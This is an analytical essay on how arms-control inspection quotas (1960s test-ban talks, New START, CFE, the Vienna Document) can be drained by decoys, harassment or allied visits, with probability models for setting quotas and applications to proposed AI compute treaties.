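# Designing challenge-inspection quotas and cost rules that decoys cannot exhaust

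## Why inspections are rationed and how a ration can be used up

Many arms-control treaties let states send inspectors onto each other's territory to check compliance, and many of them also limit how often the inspectors may come. This limit is called an inspection quota, and it usually covers a year. A state's active quota is the most inspections it may carry out in that period, and its passive quota is the most it must accept. Drafters of an international agreement to limit advanced AI will probably also have to decide how many inspections to allow, since checking what goes on in a data centre may also mean letting foreign inspectors in.

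In a routine inspection, inspectors visit a declared site, which the state has listed as holding items the treaty covers, and compare what they find with the list. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a suspected place, declared or not, prompted by doubts about the state's compliance. Under the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), both kinds fall under a quota, but a state may refuse only a challenge inspection (Federation of American Scientists, *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection*). *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scores 31 arms-control agreements on six features, including whether an inspection follows automatically or the inspected state can delay or reject it. The size of the quota is not among the six, although an automatic right to inspect is worth little after the year's quota has been used up.

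A state can manufacture the suspicion that triggers a challenge inspection, a weakness that routine inspections mostly lack. A decoy is a site or activity staged to look like a violation although it breaks no rule. Exhaustion means using up the quota, staff, money or political support for inspections so that a real violation goes uninspected. Suppose a state must accept three challenge inspections a year and has one violation to hide. If its rivals use all three on decoys, the real site is safe from challenge until the next year's quota begins.

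### Why states set a cap

In the nuclear test-ban talks of 1958 to 1963, the Soviet Union objected to inspections because of the risk of espionage. In November 1961 it withdrew an earlier offer of inspections and, according to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*, accused the West of wanting them only to send in "NATO spies". In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) wrote that he was not sure he fully understood the difficulty but would accept any reasonable provision against spying on the way to the site.

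Such safeguards offer only partial protection. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that the access which reassures one side also exposes the other. An inspector checking whether an AI training run stayed under an agreed limit might need to see chip inventories, network traffic and workloads, which could also reveal how quickly the state can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks are. A cap on inspections doesn't prevent such leaks, but it limits how often they happen.

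The planned visits were also large and expensive. On 13 March 1963, the American delegate Charles Stelle described Washington's plan to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament in Geneva (*Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Eighth Plenary Meeting*, 1963). Each team would have some 20 to 28 inspectors, who could move freely within an ellipse of 500 square kilometres, fly low over it, search the ground and, if need be, drill. The host would supply the helicopters and trucks, and could send as many observers as there were inspectors. Stelle said the visits were planned on this scale because, with quotas in single digits, each inspection had to deter and reassure as much as possible. So a smaller quota doesn't necessarily mean less intrusion, because it can lead the other side to ask for bigger visits.

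Inspections are also rationed to prevent harassment. A state that gives up the right to refuse them needs a ceiling, or a hostile neighbour could demand a visit every week. In 1958 the Western powers wanted an inspection after every suspicious event that nobody could identify, while the Soviet Union wanted a commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member state (Richards and Zavales, 1996, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*). A quota falls between those positions. In an outline of January 1963, American officials offered a bargain in which the host would not object to an inspection as long as the quota had not run out (outline kept with the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*).

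### Three inspections or seven

A ban on underground nuclear tests depended on seismology. Distant instruments pick up waves from both explosions and earthquakes, but in the late 1950s seismologists often could not tell which they had detected. The CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban* put the likely demand at perhaps 100 inspections a year, even counting only events at least as large as a five-kiloton explosion. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, gave Congress a higher figure in 1959. He said the Soviet Union and China alone had 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that nobody could distinguish from a five-kiloton test.

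Lawful human activity also produced suspicious signals. In March 1960 a Soviet chemical explosion in Kirgizia produced seismic waves that Moscow reported as equal to those of a five-kiloton nuclear test, and the American physicist Albert Latter refused to believe the report without more detail. These events created more suspicious places than inspectors could visit, as decoys would, although nobody had staged them to waste inspections.

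Washington and Moscow bargained over the number of inspections for three years. Washington asked for about 20 a year in 1960, came down to 8 to 10 in the autumn of 1962 and reached 7 in February 1963. Moscow offered 3 in August 1960, withdrew the offer in November 1961 and returned to 2 or 3 in December 1962. They disagreed partly because of a misunderstanding. Khrushchev thought that the American ambassador, Arthur Dean, had hinted at 2 to 4, but Kennedy replied that Dean had only mentioned 8 to 10.

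The American figure was initially based on a calculation. Richards and Zavales report that the proposal of February 1960 was to inspect probably 30 per cent of unidentified events, a share its drafters thought sufficient to deter cheating. This came to about 20 visits a year in the Soviet Union. If inspectors cannot tell the events apart and choose among them at random, that share is also their chance of visiting any one hidden test. By August 1962, better data had reduced the estimate to between 10 and 15 unidentified events a year of magnitude 4.75 or more. Seven inspections would have covered 47 to 70 per cent of those, and three would have covered 20 to 30 per cent, close to the share thought sufficient in 1960.

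That comparison makes the Soviet offer look better than it was, though. The 1960 proposal would have banned underground tests only above magnitude 4.75. By 1962 Washington wanted to ban smaller ones as well, and small earthquakes are much more common than large ones.

In January 1963, the Soviet negotiator Nikolai Fedorenko argued that if the United States could cut its number in half, the old number had had no foundation. His American counterpart, William Foster, doubted that any exact formula linked the seismic data to the quota and admitted that political judgments were involved. Daley reads both sides' numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty each government should accept.

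But Foster also had a practical objection to a quota of three inspections a year. He said the United States would have to hold one in reserve almost until the end of the year, which left only two for everything before that. He did not explain why, but presumably a state that knows the quota is used up can test without fear of inspection until the next year's quota begins.

In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, wrote that the talks had reached "a complete impasse" and proposed a separate quota for one earthquake-prone region. About three quarters of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kuril Islands and Kamchatka, remote areas with little of military interest. Khrushchev could keep his three inspections a year for the whole country, and the treaty could add two for the Kurils alone. Most false alarms from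 the islands would then count against the separate quota, and Wiesner thought the two quotas together would deter cheating about as well as a single quota of five. This approach suits earthquakes because they keep occurring along the same faults, but it would do less against a state that can choose where to put its decoys.

The two sides never agreed on the number of inspections. The treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, and more than 1,500 underground tests followed over the next three decades. The two sides also disagreed about what to negotiate first. In April 1963, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to Khrushchev that Moscow wanted to fix the quota before the procedures, while the West wanted the reverse (U.S. State Department, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1963). A speech in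 the Congressional Record for 1973 mentions other unresolved issues about inspection. Richards and Zavales doubt that a comprehensive ban had enough support in Congress even with an agreed number.

Seismologists later found that Romney's estimate had been badly wrong. By the early 1970s they estimated that approximately zero Soviet and Chinese earthquakes a year could be mistaken for a five-kiloton test. Better identification removed most of the need for inspections at that size. Increasing the number of visits from three to seven could not have done that. This lesson may not carry over to deliberate decoys, because a state that stages them can adapt when the instruments improve.

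### What runs out, and who drains it

The legal quota is the most visible limit to run out. On 19 March 2014, during the Crimea crisis, a Russian official announced that a coming Ukrainian visit would be the year's last on Russian territory under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. According to Interfax's *Defense Ministry* (2014), he said other states had used up the quotas. More than nine months of the year remained. His account involved only ordinary requests, with no mention of decoys.

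A state can run short of inspection teams and time before it uses up its quota. Under the CFE rules in the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Inspection*, most states need to accept only two teams on their territory at once, so a burst of suspicious activity creates a queue. The American plan of 1963 would have tied up people for longer. A team leader would have had up to five weeks to give notice that drilling was necessary, and each visit to the Soviet Union would have needed about fourteen American and British technical experts.

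Money is a separate limit, and where it takes effect depends on who pays. An inspectorate (the body that carries out inspections) can run out of money before it has used up its quota of visits.

A government's willingness to keep requesting inspections is harder to measure, but the Geneva record contains a good example of how it weakens. After better data showed that the early earthquake counts were too high, American senators said so in public. The Romanian delegate then quoted them to the conference, including the phrase "a monumental error", as proof that the demand for inspections had never had a scientific basis. Stelle had already answered, fairly, that Washington had used the best data it had at the time, but the American case was still damaged. A government that demands inspections and finds several innocent sites would be open to the same attack, and its own officials may well hesitate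 before the next request.

Three different parties can cause the drain, and what works against one may do nothing about another.

- The inspected state can stage decoys. A larger quota helps only if decoys cost more than inspections do. Cheap remote checks that settle a case before anyone travels are more promising, and so is a rule that gives an inspection back when the host's own conduct has spoiled it. Washington proposed a rule of that kind in 1963: if the host closed off a sensitive defence installation, the other side could cancel the visit without losing it from the quota.
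- An accuser can make needless requests, to harass a rival or to look around. Better sensors won't stop an accuser who doesn't care about the answer. A limit on any one state's share of the quota might, or a fee, or a vote that can halt the request.
- The inspected state's friends can use up its quota with visits that they have no wish to turn into discoveries. Friends would pay a fee gladly and pass most filters. The remedy has to be a counting rule. Under the CFE Treaty a state may inspect an ally up to five times a year, and those visits count against the ally's passive quota, leaving fewer for everyone else.

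These remedies also conflict with one another. A fee for unfounded requests is a sensible response to harassment, but an honest accuser fooled by a decoy pays the same fee. The three cases can be hard to tell apart from outside, because in each one the quota is used up and nobody has found anything.

### The designer's five decisions

In March 1963 the American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, complained that the Geneva talks still had no satisfactory answer to the question "the number of what?" The designer of an agreement must first decide what counts against the quota, and then how many inspections to allow and how inspectors should spread them over the year. The designer must also decide who, if anyone, can stop a request. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a council can do so by vote. The remaining decisions are who pays for a visit, including one that finds nothing, and what the accuser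 must check from a distance before a team sets out. Designers of proposed AI treaties face all five decisions.

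## Deciding what counts against the quota: New START, CFE and the Vienna Document

Arms control agreements since 1963 have answered Dean Rusk's question, "the number of what?", in different ways. New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, counted visits to sites that each side had listed. The CFE Treaty counts inspections of individual military units, and it counts every challenge inspection against two quotas. The Vienna Document counts inspections of whole areas, and a state has to accept only three a year. These choices determine which inspections a decoy can attract and how many it can use up.

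### New START: eighteen visits to listed places

New START came into force on 5 February 2011. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the treaty capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. The two governments told each other where these weapons were and how many warheads each missile carried, and inspectors checked these declarations on site. Each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten of Type One and eight of Type Two.

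Type One inspections covered bases for missiles, missile submarines and heavy bombers. Under the procedure in the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, a team of up to ten inspectors landed at an agreed airport and named a base within four hours. The host then had one hour to restrict the movement of missiles at that base, and of anything large enough to hold one. After that, it had 24 hours to bring the team there. At a missile base, the inspectors chose one deployed missile and counted its warheads, which were covered to hide their design. They could also inspect one launcher that the host had declared empty, and search the maintenance facility for missiles missing from the list.

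Type Two inspections mostly went to places without deployed weapons, such as storage depots, repair facilities, test ranges and plants where the host destroyed old missiles. They also covered places that a side had taken off its list. The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities* kept the old site diagram in force for these places. A state therefore couldn't escape inspection by declaring a depot closed or by redrawing its boundary when it closed.

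Repeat visits also had limits. Under Type One, a side could inspect a single base at most twice a year, however suspicious the base looked, and could inspect no more than two bases twice. A side that used all ten Type One inspections therefore had to visit at least eight different bases. Under Type Two, it could visit any one facility at most twice a year.

New START also covered trips to bases where too few weapons were present. Before the team left the airport for a Type One inspection, the host had to say how many of the base's deployed weapons were there. If fewer than half of the base's land-based missiles, fewer than 30 per cent of its submarine missiles or fewer than 70 per cent of its bombers were present, the team leader could go ahead anyway, pick another site served by the same airport, or fly home without losing an inspection from the quota. The United States had proposed a similar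 rule in 1963. New START's version stopped a host from using up the quota by emptying its bases, but the host could still spoil a visit and waste the team's time and journey.

New START did not count exhibitions against the inspection quota and set no limit on their number. When a side developed a new type of missile or converted a bomber to non-nuclear use, it invited the other side to an exhibition of the new or converted weapon. Neither side therefore had to use any of its 18 surprise inspections on these predictable visits.

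### How much of the quota the two sides used

Both countries used all 18 inspections in the first treaty year, according to a State Department release reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine. By 18 October 2012, about eight and a half months into the second year, the United States had used 14 of its 18 inspections and Russia 12, according to the department's *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two* (2012). The United States had made nine of its ten Type One inspections and five of its eight Type Two inspections. Russia had made seven Type One and five Type Two inspections.

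So the United States had one visit to an operational base left for the next three and a half months. It also had three Type Two inspections left, but it could not use them at missile or bomber bases. In 1963 William Foster had wanted to hold one inspection in reserve for much the same part of the year. The tally doesn't show whether the United States was deliberately doing the same.

Under New START, both governments had reason to make as many visits as they could, because each one confirmed part of the database even if it found nothing wrong. Using the whole quota was therefore not a sign of trouble. In a challenge inspection, by contrast, a visit to an innocent site uses up part of the accuser's quota and gains it little.

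The quota went unused after March 2020. The two governments agreed to suspend inspections because of the pandemic, and Russia barred them from its facilities in August 2022 during talks about resuming them (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections*). In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. Russia promised to stay within the central limits but stopped carrying out the verification provisions, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. American inspectors were still entitled on paper to 18 visits a year, but no counting rule helps when a government refuses every visit.

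New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025 Russia had offered to observe the numerical limits for another year, without verification. Donald Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* found no sign that he replied before the deadline. Sobhan's *New START* (2026) reported that the expiry left the United States and Russia without limits on their nuclear stockpiles for the first time in decades.

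Trump has since sought an agreement that includes China. Beijing was still reluctant in the week of the November summit in Shenzhen, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). The American, Chinese and Russian leaders agreed there on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova (2026), in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*), but a shared aim does not create inspection rights. New START's inspection rules no longer operate, though they can still serve as a model.

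### Did New START really double the inspections per site?

New START allowed 18 inspections a year, down from 28 under START I, the 1991 treaty it replaced. Critics saw the drop as a loss. Admiral Mike Mullen, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, answered that there were "almost twice as many inspections per facility" as before. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START and Verification* (2011) repeats his claim and puts the number of sites at 70 under START I and 35 under New START.

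START I allowed 0.40 inspections per site (28 ÷ 70) and New START allowed 0.51 (18 ÷ 35), an increase of 29 per cent. The rate doubles only if each of New START's ten Type One visits counts as two, which raises the total to 28 and the rate to 0.80 per site.

The doubled figure is a fair measure of the information gathered. Under START I, one inspection checked the data for a base and another counted the warheads on a missile. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010) explains that a Type One visit did both.

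It is a poor measure of how hard the quota is to exhaust, though, because a team that does two jobs at one base has still visited only one base. A cheating state would care about how many times inspectors can turn up and at how many places, and the right number for that is 18.

Even the 29 per cent increase may be too high. The 70 sites under START I included some in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, and many facilities closed after the Soviet Union broke up. As they closed, the number of START I inspections per site presumably rose. The 28 START I inspections also covered only four of the treaty's nine kinds, so the comparison leaves out some of its visits. New START probably offered somewhat more visits per site, each more thorough, but not twice as many.

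### Why decoys could not drain it, and what went unchecked

Under New START, American inspectors could visit only places that Russia listed or had once listed. If Russia had built a shed in an unlisted forest that looked from above like a hiding place for missiles, the United States could not have used an inspection on it. It could have photographed the shed from a satellite and raised it in the treaty's joint commission, and neither step would have counted against the quota.

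Staging unusual activity at a listed base would have achieved little more. Inspectors had to spread their visits over at least eight bases anyway, and those sent to that base would still have checked its missiles and warheads. The activity could have drawn a team away from another base, but at most twice a year.

This protection also meant that inspectors could not look for a missile hidden outside the listed facilities. START I had gone slightly further by listing three suspect sites for each party. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that New START dropped this list. Even at listed facilities, there were gaps in what inspectors could check. The *Annex on Inspection Activities* required the boundary on a site diagram to enclose at least the structures meant for declared weapons. If a facility consisted of several separate sites, inspectors could not inspect the roads between them, or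 any container on those roads until it reached a site.

The two sides used other means to cover the gaps. Each missile carried a unique identifier, so if inspectors had found a missile that was not in the database, it would have been evidence of cheating. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new missile left the plant at Votkinsk, and American satellites could then watch it leave. This works for long-range missiles because they are large and come from few factories. AI chips are small enough to travel in ordinary freight, so an agreement that opened only registered data centres to inspection would leave a bigger gap than New START did.

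### CFE: one challenge, two charges

The CFE Treaty, which limited tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and other heavy weapons in Europe, gave inspectors a way to reach undeclared places. It counts by "object of verification", which is usually a brigade, regiment or air wing that holds such weapons but can also be a storage site, repair unit, training school or military airfield. The inspection protocol (text published by the Federation of American Scientists) sets each state's passive quota as a percentage of its objects of verification.

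In the long-term phase of the CFE Treaty, a state with 200 objects of verification, all on its own territory, and no foreign forces stationed there must accept 30 inspections a year, or 15 per cent of its objects. Up to 23 per cent of those inspections, or 6.9, may be challenge inspections. The protocol has no rule for rounding. According to an American analysis published by the Federation of American Scientists, fractions of the declared-site quota should be rounded down because inspections must "not exceed" it. The words "up to 23 percent" suggest that the challenge quota should also be rounded down, which gives six.

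Each challenge inspection counts against both the challenge quota of six and the declared-site quota of 30, so the state never has to accept more than 30 visits in all. Other states can use all 30 visits on declared sites if they make no challenges, but only 24 if they make six.

Under this arrangement, decoys at undeclared places can absorb at most six of the 30 inspections, leaving at least 24 for the places on the list. But because each challenge also counts against the declared-site quota, 30 routine visits would use up that quota and leave no room for challenges. The protocol offers only slight protection against this, by requiring every state to accept at least one challenge a year whatever the other limits. A cheating state that worried about challenges would therefore benefit if other states spent their visits on its ordinary barracks.

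The percentages varied over the life of the treaty. For the same 200 objects, the quota was 40 inspections in the first 120 days, of which up to six could be challenges. It fell to 20 a year, with up to three challenges, during the next three years, while states destroyed or converted surplus weapons. Visits to watch the destruction partly made up for the lower rate, because they did not count against any quota and no state could refuse them. The quota then returned to 40 for another 120 days, before settling at a permanent 30 a year.

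#### Counting units instead of places

The CFE quota is a percentage, so a state gains nothing by adding harmless units to its list. Every hundred units it adds bring 15 more inspections a year. Under New START's fixed total of 18, the same number of inspections would have had to cover any extra sites.

However, a state can lower its CFE quota by merging units. According to the American analysis, a battalion normally counts as a separate object if it has its own location. But if it lies within 15 kilometres of its brigade's headquarters or of a sister battalion, the state may choose to treat it as part of the brigade. Fewer objects mean fewer inspections, although an inspection of the merged brigade gives inspectors access to all of its separate locations.

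Several units can also share one base. Inspectors visiting one unit may enter the common areas but not the areas that belong exclusively to the others, so inspecting all of a base with three brigades may take three inspections. The drafters of an AI agreement would likewise have to choose whether to count data centres, buildings or individual operators.

They would also have to decide whose quota an inspection counts against when one state operates on another's soil. The CFE protocol counts a challenge inspection against the state that owns the territory. If inspectors challenge a building that American forces use in Germany, the inspection uses up part of Germany's quota. The United States has no challenge quota, since none of its territory lies inside the treaty's area. If the same rule applied to AI, challenge inspections of a foreign company's data centre could use up the host country's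 quota.

#### What one challenge buys

A challenge inspection covers a "specified area" of up to 65 square kilometres, in which no two points may lie more than 16 kilometres apart. The maximum is about an eighth of the area of the ellipse that the United States wanted for each test-ban inspection in 1963. Up to nine inspectors have 24 hours to search the specified area and may split into three groups. They can ask for a helicopter if the area is at least 20 square kilometres.

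Inspecting an area counts as one inspection against the quota, however many buildings the inspectors enter. The other side can therefore check five decoys close together with one inspection, but would need five if the decoys were in different parts of the country. A larger area would make it harder for the host to spread decoys far enough apart to require separate inspections, but would also expose more of the host's legitimate secrets on every visit.

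The protocol also excludes many buildings by the size of their doors. If a structure can be entered only through personnel doors no more than two metres wide, the escorts may keep inspectors out, because a tank could not fit through them. As a side effect, this makes decoys more expensive, since a shed has to be large enough for a tank before it is worth inspecting. An AI agreement could not use this filter, because a rack of computer chips fits through a two-metre door.

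Inspectors may carry out sequential inspections, moving directly from one site to another nearby instead of going home after each visit. The protocol allows 48 hours in the country for the first inspection and 36 for each further one, up to ten days in total, which is enough for six inspections at that rate. This reduces travel costs, which are covered in a later section, but each inspection still counts against the quota.

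That matters when a host moves equipment. If inspectors find fewer tanks than the list shows, the host must say where the missing ones are. When more than 15 per cent are absent, the team may go there next, as a sequential inspection. It may then have used two inspections to account for one unit. New START's rule for half-empty bases was better for the inspecting side, since the team could cancel the visit without using up an inspection.

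#### Refusal without a charge

Under the CFE Treaty, the host must say within two hours whether it will accept a challenge inspection. If it refuses, it must give "all reasonable assurance" that the area holds no weapons limited by the treaty. The suspected area then goes uninspected, but the refused request does not count against the quota, and the team may name another area or a declared site instead.

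Under such a rule, a state with something to hide could refuse the one challenge that matters, but refusing is politically damaging. According to the American analysis, a state should accept requests within its quota whenever possible, and one that consistently refused could be said to be acting in "bad faith". Decoys would give the state a way to avoid that charge. If it opened six innocent areas and the six visits used up its challenge quota, it could turn down a seventh request without breaking any obligation, which would look much more respectable than refusing a request within the quota.

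The rules on delay are less complete than the rule on refusal. If something outside the inspectors' control keeps them from reaching the first site on time, they may cancel the inspection, and it does not count against any quota. Inside a challenge area, the escorts may also delay access to particular parts. If the delay exceeds four hours, the team may cancel, but the clause does not say whether the inspection still counts. An AI agreement should state that an inspection cancelled for this reason does not count. Otherwise a host could grant access, delay the team for more than four hours and use up an inspection without showing the inspectors anything.

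### Inspections by rivals and by friends

No CFE state has to accept more than half of its yearly quota from any one inspecting state. A single rival could therefore demand at most 15 visits to the state with 200 objects. According to the American analysis, this rule mainly restrained the Soviet Union in its dealings with individual NATO members. It stops one country from using the whole quota to harass another, but two countries acting together could still use all of it.

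The cap of five visits a year to an ally applies within each of the treaty's two groups, a Western one of sixteen states and an Eastern one of six. These visits count against the quota, so six allies making five each would use all 30 inspections in the example. The state's rivals would then have only the guaranteed minimum of one challenge, which the host could refuse.

Western allies could use up one another's quotas more easily than Eastern allies could. A Western state had fifteen partners, more than enough to fill a quota of 30. An Eastern state had only five, which could make 25 visits between them. Those visits would have used up the quota of a state with up to 173 objects of verification, but a state with 200 would still have owed five visits to outsiders. The Soviet Union, which the West most wanted to inspect, had even more objects and so was the hardest to shield this way. The American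 analysis uses 500 objects as an illustration, which would mean 75 inspections a year, and Soviet allies could have made only a third of those.

The negotiators clearly saw the danger. Article XIV of the treaty forbids states from using the right to inspect to "elude" the purposes of verification, and the American analysis links the rule on inspections within a group to that ban. According to the analysis, the Western states could not know in advance how often the Eastern states would inspect one another, and so could not tell how many inspections would be left for the West. Because the analysis dates from before the treaty came into force, it is good evidence that people expected this drain, but it cannot show whether any alliance ever tried it.

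The ban on eluding verification would have been hard to enforce in any case, because an ally's visit follows the same procedure as a rival's and the inspection report doesn't record its motive. The cap of five is more useful because nobody has to prove a motive. A stricter rule would exclude allies' visits from the quota. The host would then receive more visits in total, but it would have agreed to the extra ones and could be allowed to refuse them when busy.

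Honest accusers can also use up a quota that their partners need. The Western states deliberately announced active quotas that added up to more than the Eastern states were obliged to accept, so that they could stay flexible. According to the American analysis, some of them would therefore find that their partners had already used up the passive quota. If several members of an AI agreement share a right to inspect, they will need a way to agree on who goes first, or they may use up the quota on overlapping visits.

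### The Vienna Document: a year's quota gone by March

Under the Vienna Document, a state does not have to accept more than three inspections on its territory in a calendar year, or more than one from the same state. Russia's quota for 2014 ran out during the Crimea crisis, after a Russian exercise with 38,000 soldiers. Russia received three inspections in March and then refused further requests, as the rules allowed.

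Fighting broke out in eastern Ukraine the next month, and Russia's neighbours had no further right to inspect the Russian side of the border until January 2015.

This is a clear case of exhaustion, but it has not been proven deliberate. The exercise was real military activity that other governments had obvious reasons to want to see. With only three visits a year, a serious crisis could use up the quota without any plan on Russia's part, and outside observers in March 2014 could not have told whether this had been planned. Showing intent would take further evidence, such as Russian planning papers or a habit of holding conspicuous exercises early in the year and doing the sensitive work later.

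The limit of one visit per state did not help, because the requests came from different countries. The limit also applies equally to rivals and friends, so three friendly governments could use up a state's inspections for the year by making one visit each. That would take far less effort than the 30 visits in the CFE example.

The quota could instead grow with the host's activity, so that every exercise above an agreed size adds one inspection. Staging more activity would then bring more inspections rather than use up a fixed number of them. The CFE percentage already ties the quota to the number of military units. The drawback is that an honest state that trains its army often would have to accept more inspections than one that does not.

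The table sets out the main counting rules in the three agreements, with the CFE figures for a state with 200 objects of verification.

| Counting rule | Agreement | Drain it prevents | Drain or gap it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors may visit only listed or formerly listed sites | New START | Undeclared decoys cannot use up any inspections | Hidden sites go uninspected |
| Bases and other facilities have separate quotas (ten and eight) | New START | Visits to depots cannot use up visits to bases | Spare depot visits cannot go to a suspicious base |
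| No more than two bases may receive a second Type One visit in a year | New START | One odd-looking base takes at most two of ten visits | Inspectors cannot keep returning to a base they still doubt |
| A visit is free if too few weapons are present and the team leaves | New START | The host cannot use up visits by emptying its bases | The team still loses its time and journey |
| The quota is a percentage of listed units | CFE | Padding the list does not thin out inspections | Merging nearby units lowers the quota |
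| Visits to watch weapons being destroyed do not count | CFE | Routine work cannot use up the quota | None, but the host receives more visitors |
| A challenge counts against both quotas | CFE | Undeclared decoys take at most six of 30 visits | Routine visits can leave room for only one challenge |
| A refused challenge does not count | CFE | A refusal costs the accuser no inspection | The host can open innocent areas and refuse the real one |
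| One state may use no more than half the quota | CFE | A single rival cannot use it all | Two rivals together can |
| A member of the same group may make five visits, which count | CFE | One ally cannot use up the quota | Six allies can use all 30 visits |
| Three inspections a year, with one per inspecting state | Vienna Document | One state cannot use up the quota | Any three states can, whether worried neighbours or friends |

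## Choosing the number of inspections and when to spend them

Counting rules like those in New START and the CFE Treaty determine which places inspectors can visit. A quota's resistance to decoys also depends on its size and on when inspectors use it. Suppose a state has one real violation that outsiders cannot tell from the decoys around it. If inspectors choose q of the N suspicious sites at random, their chance of reaching the real one is q/N.

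One published draft of an AI treaty limits inspections to 20 a year. With that many, inspectors are certain to find a violation at one of 20 suspicious sites, but have a 20 per cent chance if there are 100 sites.

The same formula gives the number of decoys a host needs. To cut the chance that 20 inspections will include the real site to 10 per cent, the host needs 200 suspicious sites, 199 of them decoys. It must add ten more decoys for each inspection added to the quota. Inspectors who want to keep their chance at 20 per cent need one more inspection for every five new decoys. They can therefore keep pace without spending more than the host spends on those decoys, provided that a decoy costs at least a fifth as much as an inspection.

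Whether a 20 per cent chance of detection deters the host depends on how much it would gain from an undetected violation and lose from a detected one. If the gain is 1, the loss is b and the chance of detection is p, the host's expected gain is (1 − p) − bp, which is positive unless p is at least 1/(1 + b). So a 20 per cent chance deters the host only if it would lose at least four times as much from getting caught as it would gain from getting away with it. If the loss merely equals the gain, inspectors need a 50 per cent chance, or 50 inspections for 100 sites.

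Nobody can measure b with much confidence. Ruckle (1992), in *Inspection in Arms Control*, reported that analysts usually gave officials estimated probabilities of detection and let them judge by intuition which proposal to back. Ruckle, a mathematician who had held a fellowship at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought analysts had good reasons not to put a figure on the value of successful cheating: it takes a lot of work to produce, changes with the political situation and is easy for critics to attack. He advised modellers to try a range of values, which is also sensible when testing a quota.

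### Several violations, several years

A state may have more than one violation to hide. If v of the N sites are real, inspectors miss all of them only when every one of their q visits goes to an innocent site. Writing C(N, q) for the number of ways to choose q sites from N, the chance of reaching at least one real site is

1 − C(N − v, q) / C(N, q).

With three real sites among 100 and 20 inspections, the chance of missing all three is (80 × 79 × 78) / (100 × 99 × 98), or about 51 per cent. Inspectors therefore have about a 49 per cent chance of finding at least one, compared with 20 per cent if there were only one real site. For a 90 per cent chance they would need 54 inspections, compared with 90 for a single site. A cheating state that relies on decoys therefore has a reason to put its whole programme in one place. However, inspectors who find one of three sites will probably not have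 found the whole programme, since the chance that 20 inspections reach all three is below 1 per cent.

How much further years add to these chances depends on what the host does in between. If the suspicious sites stay as they are, inspectors can cross off the ones they have visited, and twenty visits a year will cover all 100 sites in five years. The host can prevent this by staging a new decoy for each one cleared, or by moving the violation to a cleared site. Inspectors then have the same 20 per cent chance of finding the violation each year, and their cumulative chance is 36 per cent after two years, 67 per cent after five and 89 per cent after ten.

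That may be good enough for a hidden stock of missiles, which stays illegal for as long as it exists. It is much less useful against a violation that ends quickly. If an AI developer needs six months for a training run above an agreed limit, and inspectors spread 20 visits evenly over the year, they will make ten visits during the run and have a 10 per cent chance of catching it. If they find the evidence three years later, the developer will already have the trained model.

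### Three ways to set the number

The simplest rule is a fixed quota, such as New START's 18 inspections, but each added decoy then lowers the chance of detection.

A quota set as a percentage of declared sites, as in the CFE Treaty, works like a flat number against undeclared decoys. Suppose a state lists 200 sites and must accept inspections equal to 10 per cent of them. It must accept 20 inspections, even after staging 100 decoys in places it has not listed. If it listed the decoys too, the quota would rise by only ten inspections, half the increase inspectors would need to keep a 20 per cent chance.

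The quota could instead rise with the number of unresolved alerts, meaning suspicious events that remote checks have failed to explain. The American proposal of 1960 to inspect about 30 per cent of unidentified seismic events was a rule of this kind. It would have kept the chance of detection at about 30 per cent however many decoys the host staged.

The table compares a flat quota with two versions of the alert rule, assuming every suspicious site counts as one alert. Each entry gives the chance of reaching one real site, with the number of visits in brackets.

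| Suspicious sites | Flat quota of 20 | 30 per cent of alerts | 30 per cent of alerts, but at least 20 visits and at most 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% (20) | 30% (6) | 100% (20) |
| 50 | 40% (20) | 30% (15) | 40% (20) |
| 100 | 20% (20) | 30% (30) | 30% (30) |
| 200 | 10% (20) | 30% (60) | 30% (60) |
| 400 | 5% (20) | 30% (120) | 15% (60) |

An alert rule could invite harassment, because an accuser that controls the alerts can raise its own quota. It would get 30 visits by raising 100 flimsy alerts. Ruckle described each side of a negotiation as a mixture of five goals, represented by an inspector, an evader, a diplomat, a spy and a counterspy. The inspector and the spy both want frequent visits, so the other side cannot tell from a request for more visits which of the two is behind it. He also expected each side to use every privilege a treaty gave it, which fits both sides' use of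 all 18 inspections in New START's first year. The remedy is to count only alerts from sensors or analysts that both sides accept, and to set a ceiling.

Until the quota reaches its ceiling, the rule does not reward staging, because extra decoys leave the chance of detection unchanged and bring more foreign inspectors into the country. The decoys can still exhaust the inspectorate's staff and money, and 120 visits a year would strain most budgets. Once the quota reaches its ceiling, extra decoys do lower the chance of detection, but the host needs 600 suspicious sites to bring it down to 10 per cent, compared with 200 under the flat quota. Like a quota that grows with military exercises, the rule also burdens some honest states. The Soviet Union, for example, would have received more visits because it had more earthquakes.

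The version with a floor and a ceiling seems the best of these. Without a floor, a percentage quota allows too few visits when there are few alerts, even though inspectors could otherwise check them all.

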